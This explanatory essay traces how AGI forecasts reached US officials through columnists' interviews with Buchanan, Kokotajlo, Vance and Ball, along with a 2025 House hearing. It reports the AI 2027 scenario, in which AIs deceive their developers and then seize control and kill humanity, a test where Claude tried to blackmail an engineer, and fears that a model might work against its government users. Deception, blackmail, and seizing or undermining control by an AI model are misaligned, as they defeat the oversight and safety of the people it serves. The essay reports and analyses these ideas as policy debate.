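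Nelson also reached senators without Klein. On 24 October she appeared at one of Schumer's AI forums, where she urged Congress to authorise or fund auditing frameworks and said that "now is not the time to pause" (*Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, 2023). The forums led to a bipartisan plan in 2024, which Schumer presented in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The plan recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, but it was not a law and did not itself provide money.

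Klein's political forecasts had mixed results. He was right that a pause and licensing would struggle. Biden did act before any disaster, but by executive order, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Klein also said that advocates could win a fight over strict interpretability rules, but they did not in those two years. In June 2026 President Trump, who had rescinded Biden's order, signed his own. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing before release but does not require a licence, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

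## Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, March 2025

In 2023 Klein had complained that AI safety researchers hardly tried to meet anyone in government. By early 2025, AI lab employees, researchers who followed the labs' work, and former White House officials were calling him, according to *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, New York Times Opinion's notes to his podcast episode of 4 March. Over a couple of months, they told him that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term and that the country was not ready.

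One of the callers was Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's top adviser on AI. Klein was therefore choosing among people who already wanted to warn him, since someone who thought AGI was decades away had no reason to call. Klein said he invited Buchanan because Buchanan had been at the centre of the government's work on AI and had no connection to an AI lab.

### Buchanan's work in the White House

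Buchanan worked in the White House throughout Biden's term. His posts included director for technology and national security on the National Security Council and special adviser for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Ben Buchanan*. As special adviser, he coordinated the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

Buchanan gave his own account of those years in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. He and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would largely determine who led in AI. They based this on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. They spent 2021 and 2022 working on export controls to stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips. The administration issued the controls in October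 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Officials justified the controls by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons research and codebreaking, and Buchanan said the policy makes sense even for people who don't expect AGI. He wishes the administration had been tougher on chip-making equipment and had moved sooner to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which it did only a couple of years after the first controls. He said the government hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to improve its ability to deal with AI.

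The administration asked less of American companies. In a podcast on Audioboom, Buchanan defended the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the White House. The host, Tammy Haddad, objected that nobody reads their privacy settings. Buchanan replied that companies now published long safety-testing reports with each major model, and that anyone could use the reports to hold them to their commitments.

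Buchanan knew more than most outsiders about how the government saw AI. He also had a record to defend while a new administration was deciding which of Biden's policies to keep.

### What Buchanan told Klein

*The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, a post on the trade blog Marketing AI Institute, summarised Buchanan's forecast as AGI within a few years, probably during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (Lee, 2025) described the forecast as transformative AI, probably before the end of the decade. In the interview, Klein gave a tighter version without the "probably", speaking of the technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame", which would mean by March 2028.

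Buchanan argued that AGI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" and that American security depended on keeping the lead over China. Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Klein had quoted in 2023, criticized the interview in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* for offering few detailed scenarios. Noting that companies had been copying one another's models quickly, he asked whether a six-month lead would give a country a permanent advantage or only a modest rise in GDP.

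Buchanan gave a fuller argument in the ChinaTalk interview. He divided the competition with China into three contests: to build the best models, to win foreign markets, and to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He said a country could win the first and lose the third, just as Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War but Germany worked out how to use it.

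Buchanan studied cyber operations before AI, and called them a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. When he joined the White House, he already expected AI to affect these operations, and by late 2025 he was discussing how it could automate the search for unknown software flaws and speed up intrusions. He also told Klein that security around the AI labs was too lax, and gave the example of house parties in San Francisco. Lax security undermines export controls, because a country that can't buy the best chips could still steal a finished model or the ideas behind it.

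The interview also covered jobs and surveillance. These subjects most interested the blogger Belshaw, who wrote in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* that AI was already affecting the labour market. Buchanan warned of "a fundamental encroachment on rights" if governments and companies used AI widely without checks. He also argued that safety rules had helped the early railway industry, a point Marcus praised.

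The episode's title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, was a stronger claim than one former official could establish. Readers discussed it in a thread of the same name on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that Buchanan was describing the previous administration, and that its successor was deliberately breaking with it. Another thought "the government" was too large and divided to know anything complicated, since some teams might understand AI well while others wouldn't know where to start.

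### Whether it mattered that no lab was paying him

Klein told listeners that Buchanan was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say that AGI was coming. This was a reasonable but limited point, since a lab can raise money more easily if investors believe that AGI is near. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read added that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI.

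Buchanan later became an adviser to Anthropic. The earliest known report of this is *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), published on 30 May, 87 days after the episode. Albergotti wrote that Buchanan "has been working for Anthropic on safety and other issues". The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also called him an adviser. No published account appears to give his start date, his hours or what Anthropic paid him.

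Buchanan's role at Anthropic seems to have been a side job. Albergotti wrote that Anthropic had hired two other Biden officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, but called Buchanan an adviser. Buchanan is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The Knight and Berkman Klein biographies list his university and White House posts but not Anthropic, and ChinaTalk introduced him without mentioning the company. Short biographies often omit advisory work, so the omissions don't show when the role began or whether it had ended. Still, because of them, people could read or hear Buchanan on AI policy without learning that a lab had employed him as an adviser.

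Klein's statement may have been entirely accurate on 4 March. It would have been wrong if Buchanan had already started at Anthropic, but there is no evidence that he had, or that he and the company were discussing a job when he called Klein.

Buchanan's views on chips predate his role with Anthropic. In the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, he published an essay in Foreign Affairs arguing that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In December 2024, while still in office, he defended the chip controls and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as parts of one consistent policy, according to a transcript posted by The Cipher Brief (2024). Anthropic therefore can't have bought these opinions, though it may have wanted him because he held them.

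There is less evidence on the claim that mattered most to Klein, that AGI would probably arrive by early 2029. The 2020 essay was about what drives progress in AI, and its argument is compatible with many different dates. Buchanan also says the strongest technical signal of that period was probably a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. He shared important assumptions with the company's founders years before he advised them.

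Buchanan's comments on the Gulf states come closest to testing whether the job changed his views. Combs (2025), in *Former White House adviser praises Middle East's 'AI conviction'*, reported that on 7 April 2025 he praised Middle Eastern governments' "conviction" on AI and called for stronger partnerships with them. By the end of May, according to Albergotti's anonymous source, he was opposing the Trump administration's deal to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. This may not be a reversal in Anthropic's favour, since he could want partnerships and still object to the number of chips in a particular deal. He had helped to design the AI diffusion rule, a Biden policy that limited chip sales to the Gulf, and even in April he had said that the US should keep its lead.

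The absence of lab funding was also only limited evidence that officials' views were independent, since an official can sincerely repeat a company's forecast without being paid to. Marcus argued that companies had persuaded many officials without technical expertise that AGI was closer than it was. According to Marcus, Klein gave little reason for changing his own mind beyond what people in industry and government had told him and a good experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that writes reports. If the officials had learned their timelines from the labs, Klein was counting some of the same evidence twice.

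Marcus thought there was almost no chance of AGI within three years, and he listed reasons that Klein had left out, including the mixed reviews of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He based that forecast on the models of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to AI now, but the objection to Klein's sourcing doesn't depend on the forecast.

Buchanan also had an indirect financial link to Anthropic before he entered government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he joined the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At the time, CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was one of the largest backers when Anthropic first raised money in 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's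 salary while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

The Examiner acknowledged that these ties don't show that CSET's donors dictated Buchanan's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Klein's test covered only whether a lab was paying Buchanan, so it couldn't have detected a link of this kind.

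Buchanan's most obvious stake in March 2025 was his reputation. If AGI was close and depended on computing power, the chip controls would look farsighted. If AGI wasn't close, he would have spent much of his time in government on a less important problem.

### Klein's complaint that the warnings lacked policies

Klein grew frustrated during the interview. People told him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was about to arrive, but he said "things get a little hazy" when he asked them what to do. He told Buchanan that the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back and had relied on voluntary measures, although the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order was mandatory. Yet investors such as Marc Andreessen had attacked the administration fiercely. Klein wondered whether the two sides disagreed about any policy, or only about tone.

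Buchanan answered that a person can see a technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, and that governments should understand a policy before adopting it. Marcus took this as gentle criticism of Klein's confidence about AGI's arrival. Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan was uncertain about what to do, not about timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might well be right.

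A LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same exchange. The commenter argued that anyone who really expected AGI soon would want the government to nationalise the labs or ban the work immediately, which implied that officials who asked for so little could not have grasped what they were predicting. The commenter was very sceptical of the labs' timelines, but thought even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify decisive action.

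Ten days after the episode, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who had once worked for Klein, took up the complaint in an article, writing in its title that nobody knew what to do about AGI. Lee wrote that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but it wasn't clear what that would mean in practice.

The best reply is that governments can prepare for AGI without first agreeing on what it will be like. The ability to test AI models properly, for example, will be useful to a government whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. Buchanan told Klein that chip controls were "a robustly good thing" because they gained time, and that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, would help whoever was in power. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a similar argument in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, favouring "robust" steps that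 the country was unlikely to regret. He said that many measures against catastrophes also make ordinary products more reliable and reduce present harms, such as chatbots assisting teenagers' suicides.

This reply still leaves out the hardest decisions. A step is robust only if it is worth taking in most possible futures, which rules out drastic measures that make sense only if AGI is close. If Klein's callers were right, those measures most needed debate. People also disagree about which steps are robust. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a later attempt at the kind of list Lee wanted, notes that some plans would tighten export controls on China and others would remove them. It also says that people working on AGI strategy lack a shared vocabulary and sometimes misunderstand each other.

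Buchanan later described the limits of chip controls. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power "buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". The controls therefore left open how to use that time, which was roughly what Klein and Lee had been asking.

Critics of the AI industry objected instead to the way people talk about AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the interview while arguing that both Biden and Trump helped American companies race towards AGI. It says that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. Read thought that journalists should drop the term AGI because it has no agreed definition and nobody could say when a company had reached it.

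### The House hearing of June 2025

By the summer, people worried about AGI were taking specific proposals to Congress. On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI, and the transcript is public as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The witnesses were Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank.

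Beall asked for a classified programme to test whether AI systems could escape human control or help make weapons. He also wanted Congress to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He said the US should consider a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Clark asked for stronger export controls and more federal capacity to test models, with standard national security tests ready within a year. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested making some checks mandatory, Clark said it was too early.

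The answers on jobs were as vague as the ones that had frustrated Klein. When Khanna asked what the government should do if AI replaced entry-level workers, Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. Khanna asked for other ideas, and Clark said again that they had to start with data. Beall feared that people might become unemployable, but he proposed no policy either.

Nobody who spoke at the hearing named Klein, Douthat, Friedman or any other columnist, or mentioned Buchanan or the interview, though members did credit other sources.

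| Member | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Neal Dunn, Republican | Clark's newsletter, Import AI | A test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer |
| Ro Khanna, Democrat | Research by the economist Daron Acemoglu | Changing the tax code to favour hiring people over robots |
| Seth Moulton, Democrat | His own Boston Globe op-ed from two years earlier | The danger of losing an AI arms race |
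| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | An analysis by Politico | Clean energy projects at risk from the loss of tax credits |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | A public proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A tax on AI companies' revenue |

The hearing provides no evidence of exposure to the interview or attribution to it, even though the two covered very similar subjects and members named newsletters, articles and research they had read. But this was a single 100-minute hearing, and the transcript omits the witnesses' written statements. A member could have cited the interview elsewhere, or heard it without saying so. Republicans, who chaired the committee, also had less reason to cite a Times podcast with a Biden official as its guest.

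Buchanan's policies came up, though no one mentioned him by name. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, praised the Trump administration for repealing the diffusion rule. Torres asked whether a flaw in the 2022 chip controls had let China buy chips with too much memory bandwidth. Hinson also noted that key people at Anthropic had worked at Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration, and asked Clark how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic employed people from many backgrounds and wanted to win the race with reliable technology, but he did not describe any procedure for handling conflicts.

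After the interview, the administration moved away from Buchanan's position on chips. In July he reached Times readers directly, without a columnist, in an essay that called Trump's policy on selling AI chips to China a "profound mistake", as Raw Story reported.

People in and around government were also hearing the forecast that had alarmed Klein from other sources. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Farrell described a conversation with someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. When Farrell objected that the cuts would damage the government's ability to act, the person replied, in effect, that this didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

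Committee members heard a similar date from a lab when Clark testified that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. That was earlier than the latest date in Buchanan's forecast. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled an earlier meeting at which Clark had described giving Claude his diary entries after the birth of his child and asking it what he had left out.

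## Ross Douthat, the AI 2027 forecast and JD Vance

Nobody at the House hearing mentioned a columnist, but a month earlier Vice President JD Vance had told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a forecast by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The forecast was almost certainly *AI 2027*, and the guest was its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Officials as senior as Vance rarely say on the record what they have read about AI. But Vance also said he hadn't listened to the podcast, so the forecast may have reached him without a columnist's help.

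### The scenario and its two endings

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI grew more powerful. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It illustrates how this might happen with a story about a leading American AI company and its Chinese rival.

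Several of the other authors came from the AI safety community. According to the biographies Kokotajlo and colleagues published with the scenario, Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and founded the Center for AI Policy. Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND think tank's forecasting leaderboard, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who had held an AI policy fellowship. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. His announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists Jonas Vollmer as a team member. Vollmer's investment firm had bought an early stake in Anthropic, which linked the project to a frontier lab.

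Kokotajlo's record gave people a reason to take the forecast seriously. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The team admits that he also got many things wrong.

In the scenario, AI companies concentrate on automating their own programming, and by early 2027 they have an AI that codes better than any person. It speeds up research on the next AI, which speeds up research further. In about a year, AI systems go from being not very different from those of 2025 to outdoing the best humans at everything.

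Meanwhile, the company rewards its AIs for impressive research and gives them some training in honesty, but nobody can look inside them to check whether they are honest. The AIs learn whatever goals earn high ratings, including seeming trustworthy. By the third quarter of 2027, AIs do all of the company's research, and staff find signs that the AIs are deceiving them. The company can choose a quick fix or a thorough one, and "AI 2027" describes what follows from each choice.

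In the "race" ending, the company chooses the quick fix, which only hides the problem. The government, fearing China, gives the AIs more and more control of the economy and the armed forces. Once the AIs are powerful enough to stop pretending, they kill everyone, because people are in the way of their expansion. In the "slowdown" ending, the company fixes the problem properly, and the AIs keep serving the companies and governments that run them. Goods become abundant and almost nobody has a job. Kokotajlo sees a danger here too, since rulers who command such AIs no longer depend on their people for wealth or soldiers.

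MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the forecast but called its race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the forecast is so detailed. A vague forecast is more likely to be right, he said, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to think through, even if it is unlikely. A dated story is also easier for a busy politician to remember than a range of probabilities. But people may remember the year and forget that it came from one scenario among many.

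### What Douthat asked and doubted

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo for the 15 May episode of Interesting Times. Douthat said he had read the forecast quickly when it appeared, spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts, and then gone back to tariffs and the new pope. Kokotajlo said early on that the scenario was only one possibility and that he now thought 2028 likelier than 2027. The Times still headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", so anyone who saw only the headline would have missed his later date.

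Douthat had no second guest to argue the other side, so he raised the objections himself, mainly about the speed of the forecast. He had written about zoning, and he pointed out that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, which people would still control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to get from the best design for a robot plumber to large numbers of factories making the robots.

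Kokotajlo expected AI to transform the economy much faster. He imagined AIs telling a president that they could do it in one year if he cut red tape, or in ten if he didn't, while China pressed ahead. American car factories took a couple of years to switch to making bombers in the Second World War, and he thought superintelligences might manage a similar change in six months. He also argued that slowing the transition from one year to five would not help much if the AIs had already deceived the White House and the companies into trusting them. People would have more time to turn the situation around, but he didn't see how they would do it.

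Douthat also asked whether AI's tendency to make things up might hold it back. Kokotajlo agreed that most such errors were mistakes, and reserved the word "lies" for cases where there was evidence that a model knew its answer was false. He was glad these cases were already happening, because they gave companies a couple of years to work on a small version of the problem. Douthat also questioned how much power intelligence can bring. He argued that an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency can't take over a democracy, and that many people might keep hiring human plumbers and assistants out of stubbornness.

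Douthat said that governments are very bad at regulating against problems they have not yet experienced, much as Klein had told safety researchers in 2023. He suggested that people who wanted limits on AI might have to root for an accident that killed people. Kokotajlo replied that by the time this particular disaster happened, it would be too late to regulate.

Kokotajlo said that Congress should at least be able to see what the most powerful AIs were doing, and that a democratic body could decide their goals. Neither man discussed a particular law or agency. An official who listened would have heard a vivid account of the danger but, as with Klein's callers, few suggestions for addressing it.

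### What Vance said he had read

Vance offered Douthat an interview while he was in Rome for the new pope's inaugural Mass. They spoke at the US Embassy to the Vatican on 19 May, after Vance's audience with Leo XIV, and the Times published the conversation two days later as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Much of it was about immigration.

When Douthat and Vance turned to AI, Vance said that cybersecurity might soon disappear, leaving bank accounts unsafe, and that AI might disrupt communications in space. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast, and Douthat assured him that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the exchange from the Times transcript in *AI #117*.

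Vance did not name the paper or its author, but Kokotajlo's episode had come out only four days earlier, and Douthat seemed to have no doubt which guest Vance meant. If Vance's word is reliable, there is good evidence that he had been exposed to the forecast. There is no evidence that he knew more about the podcast episode than that it existed, which an aide could have told him while preparing him for the interview.

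It is unclear when Vance read the forecast. It had been public for six weeks when the podcast appeared, so he could have found it before then. But he or his staff may have looked it up after 15 May because Douthat had just interviewed its author. In that case Douthat would deserve some credit for Vance reading it, even though Vance never heard the episode.

Douthat and Vance may also have talked about AI privately. In a second interview, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration* (June 2026), Douthat read aloud a passage from Vance's memoir about a conversation with a conservative Catholic writer in a hotel bar, and said that he was the writer. The conversation was about Pope Francis, and nothing suggests that they discussed AI that night, but it shows that a columnist can talk to an official without leaving a public record.

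Mowshowitz credited the forecast itself. He told readers they would be surprised who might read a good essay, and added that Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay about AGI. He also quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so it might as well be from people who know the subject. If they are right, researchers who write well enough may not need a columnist to reach policymakers.

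Reading the forecast doesn't seem to have persuaded Vance of its central claim. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change", while AI 2027 described a transformation within a year or two. On jobs, he said that the US had more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented, and that AI might let truck drivers work better hours for higher pay. On the podcast, which Vance may not have heard, Kokotajlo had answered this kind of argument by saying that an AGI could also do whatever new jobs people moved into.

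Vance was more worried about relationships. He feared that millions of teenagers would talk to chatbots designed to hook them and then find other people less satisfying. He had discussed this with the Pope that day.

### Two readings of his answer on a pause

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "I don't know," Vance said. "That's a good question." He asked whether the People's Republic of China would pause too, and said that if it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

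Vance said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, or at least not on the scale required, but he thought the Church was. He said one of his prayers for Leo's papacy was that the Pope would recognise this.

Mowshowitz was encouraged by Vance's answer, which he took to mean that Vance would support a pause if it was necessary and China joined in. He considered that a reasonable opening position and "a lot better than I would have expected". A year or two earlier, few people would have expected a vice president to seriously discuss stopping AI development.

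The less hopeful reading is that Vance rejected a pause because of China. If the US would pause only after China agreed to, and nobody was negotiating such an agreement, his answer amounted to a no. He could easily have said that the government should work on an agreement, but he talked about the Pope instead.

Both readings go a little beyond what Vance said. Douthat asked whether the government was capable of pausing, not whether it should, and Vance said he didn't know. But Vance's worry about China closely resembles the forecast's own argument. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that if one country held back its superintelligences, a country that used them freely would completely dominate it after a year or so. An official who accepts this but doubts that AIs will deceive their makers could reasonably conclude that the US should hurry, which is the opposite of the lesson Kokotajlo intended. Kokotajlo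 stressed that the scenario was a forecast and "not a recommendation".

### Vance's position before and after

Three months before the interview, Vance had explained the Trump administration's approach at an international AI summit in Paris. Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America’s AI Doctrine*, summarised the speech as a promise that America would lead in AI and resist excessive regulation. In Paris that year, Vance also compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution. According to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, Vance said both were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones.

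Vance's remarks in Rome were gloomier than his Paris speech, but they don't show that the forecast changed his mind. He may have held both sets of views all along. In Paris he was announcing government policy to foreign leaders, while in Rome he was talking with Douthat, a fellow Catholic, about what troubled him.

Vance was still interested in the Pope's guidance in May 2026, when he told reporters that he was looking forward to reading Leo's encyclical on AI, according to The Dialog's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). A week later he said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", as Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo’s AI Warnings Profound* (2026) reported, citing NBC News.

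Douthat interviewed Vance a second time about three weeks later. They discussed the Pope at some length, but only his criticism of the war with Iran. Douthat had limited time and a new peace deal to ask about. AI did not come up, so he never learned whether Vance had thought any further about a pause.

The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), published that same week, found it unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

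By September 2026 the heads of the labs were issuing their own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people could lose control of the future to AI. According to Sunil, Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and thought it might be a "Trojan horse". Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported that he told the labs not to build a Frankenstein and then ask for regulation. He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that dealt with the risks and kept the US ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

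At the end of the month Vance dismissed the most extreme fears about AI, saying that many Americans thought of Skynet when they heard about it but "that's just not gonna happen". In the same remarks, reported in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he named hacking as the most obvious harm from frontier models so far. He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add regulation later if they failed. In October, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), he compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to Covid-19.

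He had the same worry about hacking as in Rome, but he no longer needed a forecast to support it, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had forced the White House to deal with the problem that spring.

Vance did change his emphasis on work. In Rome he had said that mass job losses were not his main concern. In a speech at Samford University, which the Russian site Infox.ru (2026) reported on 2 December, he warned that AI could turn Americans into something like wage slaves in their own country. This warning is closer to Kokotajlo's fear that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power. But he gave the speech more than a year and a half after reading the forecast, when many other people were making similar warnings, so it is weak evidence of Kokotajlo's influence and weaker still of Douthat's.

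Vance's political position also makes it hard to tell what he believes about AI. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026), and a vice president can't easily contradict that. Yet the same month, Vance told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, as Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called this half-sceptical stance an act, and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance could equally be sincere, since he told Douthat in 2025 that AI might be "profoundly dark" for human relationships.

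No decision by Vance or the administration can be traced to the forecast or to Douthat's interview with its author.

### The forecast in late 2026

Kokotajlo had begun to push back his estimated date before Vance said he had read the forecast. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the scenario's pace matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing, meaning Kokotajlo thought AI was as likely to progress faster as slower. By the Douthat interview, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to 2028. In November 2025 he wrote on X that he was usually saying around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

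In July 2026 Larsen helped present a plan for avoiding the forecast's race ending. He wanted the move to superintelligence to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan called for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China. Verification would let each country check that the other had slowed down, so the plan was in effect a reply to the question Vance had asked in Rome. Two months later Vance was still talking about staying ahead of China.

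Political events have only partly matched what Kokotajlo described to Douthat. He expected the executive branch to recognize the power of the labs and try to take some control of them, but in September 2026 Vance was telling the labs to take responsibility for their own products. Kokotajlo also described lab leaders who expected AI to run everything while people sipped margaritas, but by then Amodei was publicly asking for the industry to slow down. But fear of falling behind China has shaped the government's position much as Kokotajlo predicted.

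The scenario's most important technical predictions are for dates still in the future. In it, an AI that outperforms every human programmer arrives in early 2027, and the choice between the quick fix and the thorough one comes in the third quarter of that year.

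## Ezra Klein's interviews with Dean Ball and Alex Bores, spring 2026

In spring 2026, Klein interviewed two AI policymakers about fights that were already under way, whereas Kokotajlo had given Douthat a forecast. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had turned against the Trump administration over its treatment of Anthropic. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had written one of the first state laws on AI safety and was running for Congress, opposed by a committee funded by AI executives and investors. The main decisions in both fights have known dates, which rule out some claims that the interviews influenced them.

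### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person decides to kill. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

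That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

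Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In his interview with Ball in the first week of March, *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Klein (2026) said that the government had used the label against foreign companies such as Huawei, but never against an American one.

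Klein, who had talked to people on both sides, said the negotiations finally broke down over a clause that stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse personal data bought in bulk from companies. Ball explained that such analysis may not legally count as "surveillance", even if the data show where someone goes and what they do online. He recalled that one intelligence agency said it would need eight million analysts to process everything it collects in a year. Both the law and a shortage of staff have therefore protected Americans' privacy, and AI could end the shortage without any change in the law.

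### Ball's objection

Ball accepted much of the Pentagon's case. He thought that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready, and that a ban on them felt more like public policy than a contract term. He considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to cancel the contract and to stop companies such as Palantir from using Claude in their work for it. In Amodei's place, he might have refused to sell Claude for these purposes until Congress had passed a law. He also thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the trouble because it had rushed into national security work.

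Ball opposed the punishment. Anthropic might not survive if every military contractor had to cut all ties with it, and Ball called this "corporate murder". He also doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to order the cutoff.

Ball also saw a threat to free speech. Developers can't write a rule for every situation a model will meet, so they try to train it to have good values and to use judgement. Ball argued that choosing those values is a moral and political act, much like speech. He told Klein that a government that destroys a company for choosing the wrong values is deciding which values an AI may have, and he called this "fascism."

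Klein answered with the best defence of the label he had heard from Trump officials, although some he talked to didn't defend it. The argument was that Claude might learn to see the administration as a threat to democracy and start working against it from inside government systems. Klein pointed out that a Democratic president could fear the same of a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Ball agreed that this was a real problem, but he thought it justified removing a model from government systems, not ruining the company that made it.

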